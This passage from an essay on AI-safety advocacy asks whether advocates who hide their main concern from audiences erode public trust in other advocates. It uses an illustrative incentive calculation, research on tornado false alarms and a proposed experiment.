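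An advocate can prepare for this by assuming that every audience will eventually hear what she told the others. If she had told the union about her larger fear, even in one sentence, a recording of that would protect her better than any later explanation.

### Who bears the loss

If the branch stops trusting Nora, she has lost an ally through her own choice, and the distrust may spread to other people. Weiss-Blatt used posts from as far back as 2011 to cast doubt on current lobbying, including by people who had no part in the old discussions. Kotcher and colleagues found no such spread from Dr Wilson to other climate scientists, but he had advocated openly and had not been caught hiding anything.

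If distrust does spread, each organisation has too little reason to be careful. Suppose one of twenty AI-safety groups gains 100 supporters by hiding its main concern, and a journalist has a one in five chance of exposing it. If exposed, the groups would lose 1,000 supporters, split equally among them. The group that hid its concern expects to lose 10 supporters (a fifth of 50), leaving it 90 ahead. All twenty together expect to lose 200, twice what the one group gained. These numbers are invented, but the incentive exists whenever one group keeps the benefit and others share the loss.

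Candid advocates, by contrast, lose viewers or get a cooler reception as soon as they disclose, while the reputation they build also helps groups that disclose nothing. Funders could change this by making disclosure a condition of their grants. The Future of Life Institute, for example, could extend its existing disclosure rule to cover its main concern.

A fall in trust doesn't always harm the public. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that people should aim to trust the trustworthy, which is different from trusting more. If advocates exaggerate, their listeners are better off discounting what they say. Lower trust does harm when people can't tell which advocates exaggerate and so discount them all, or when they discount a true warning.

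Research on tornadoes suggests how serious this could be. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes in the United States tended to kill and injure more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms. False alarms are usually honest mistakes, which people might forgive more readily than a campaign that misled them on purpose, so exposed tailoring could have a worse effect. However, the public would have longer to check a warning about AI than the minutes a tornado warning allows, and could consult other sources.

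Researchers could measure much of this directly. One group would hear a talk about jobs in which the speaker mentions her fear of extinction. A second group would hear the same talk without that mention, and half of them would discover her fear a week later. After another month, a different organisation would send everyone a warning about a dangerous AI system, with a simple request to act on it. How the people who had discovered the omission responded would show whether silence like Nora's can damage advocates who had nothing to do with it.
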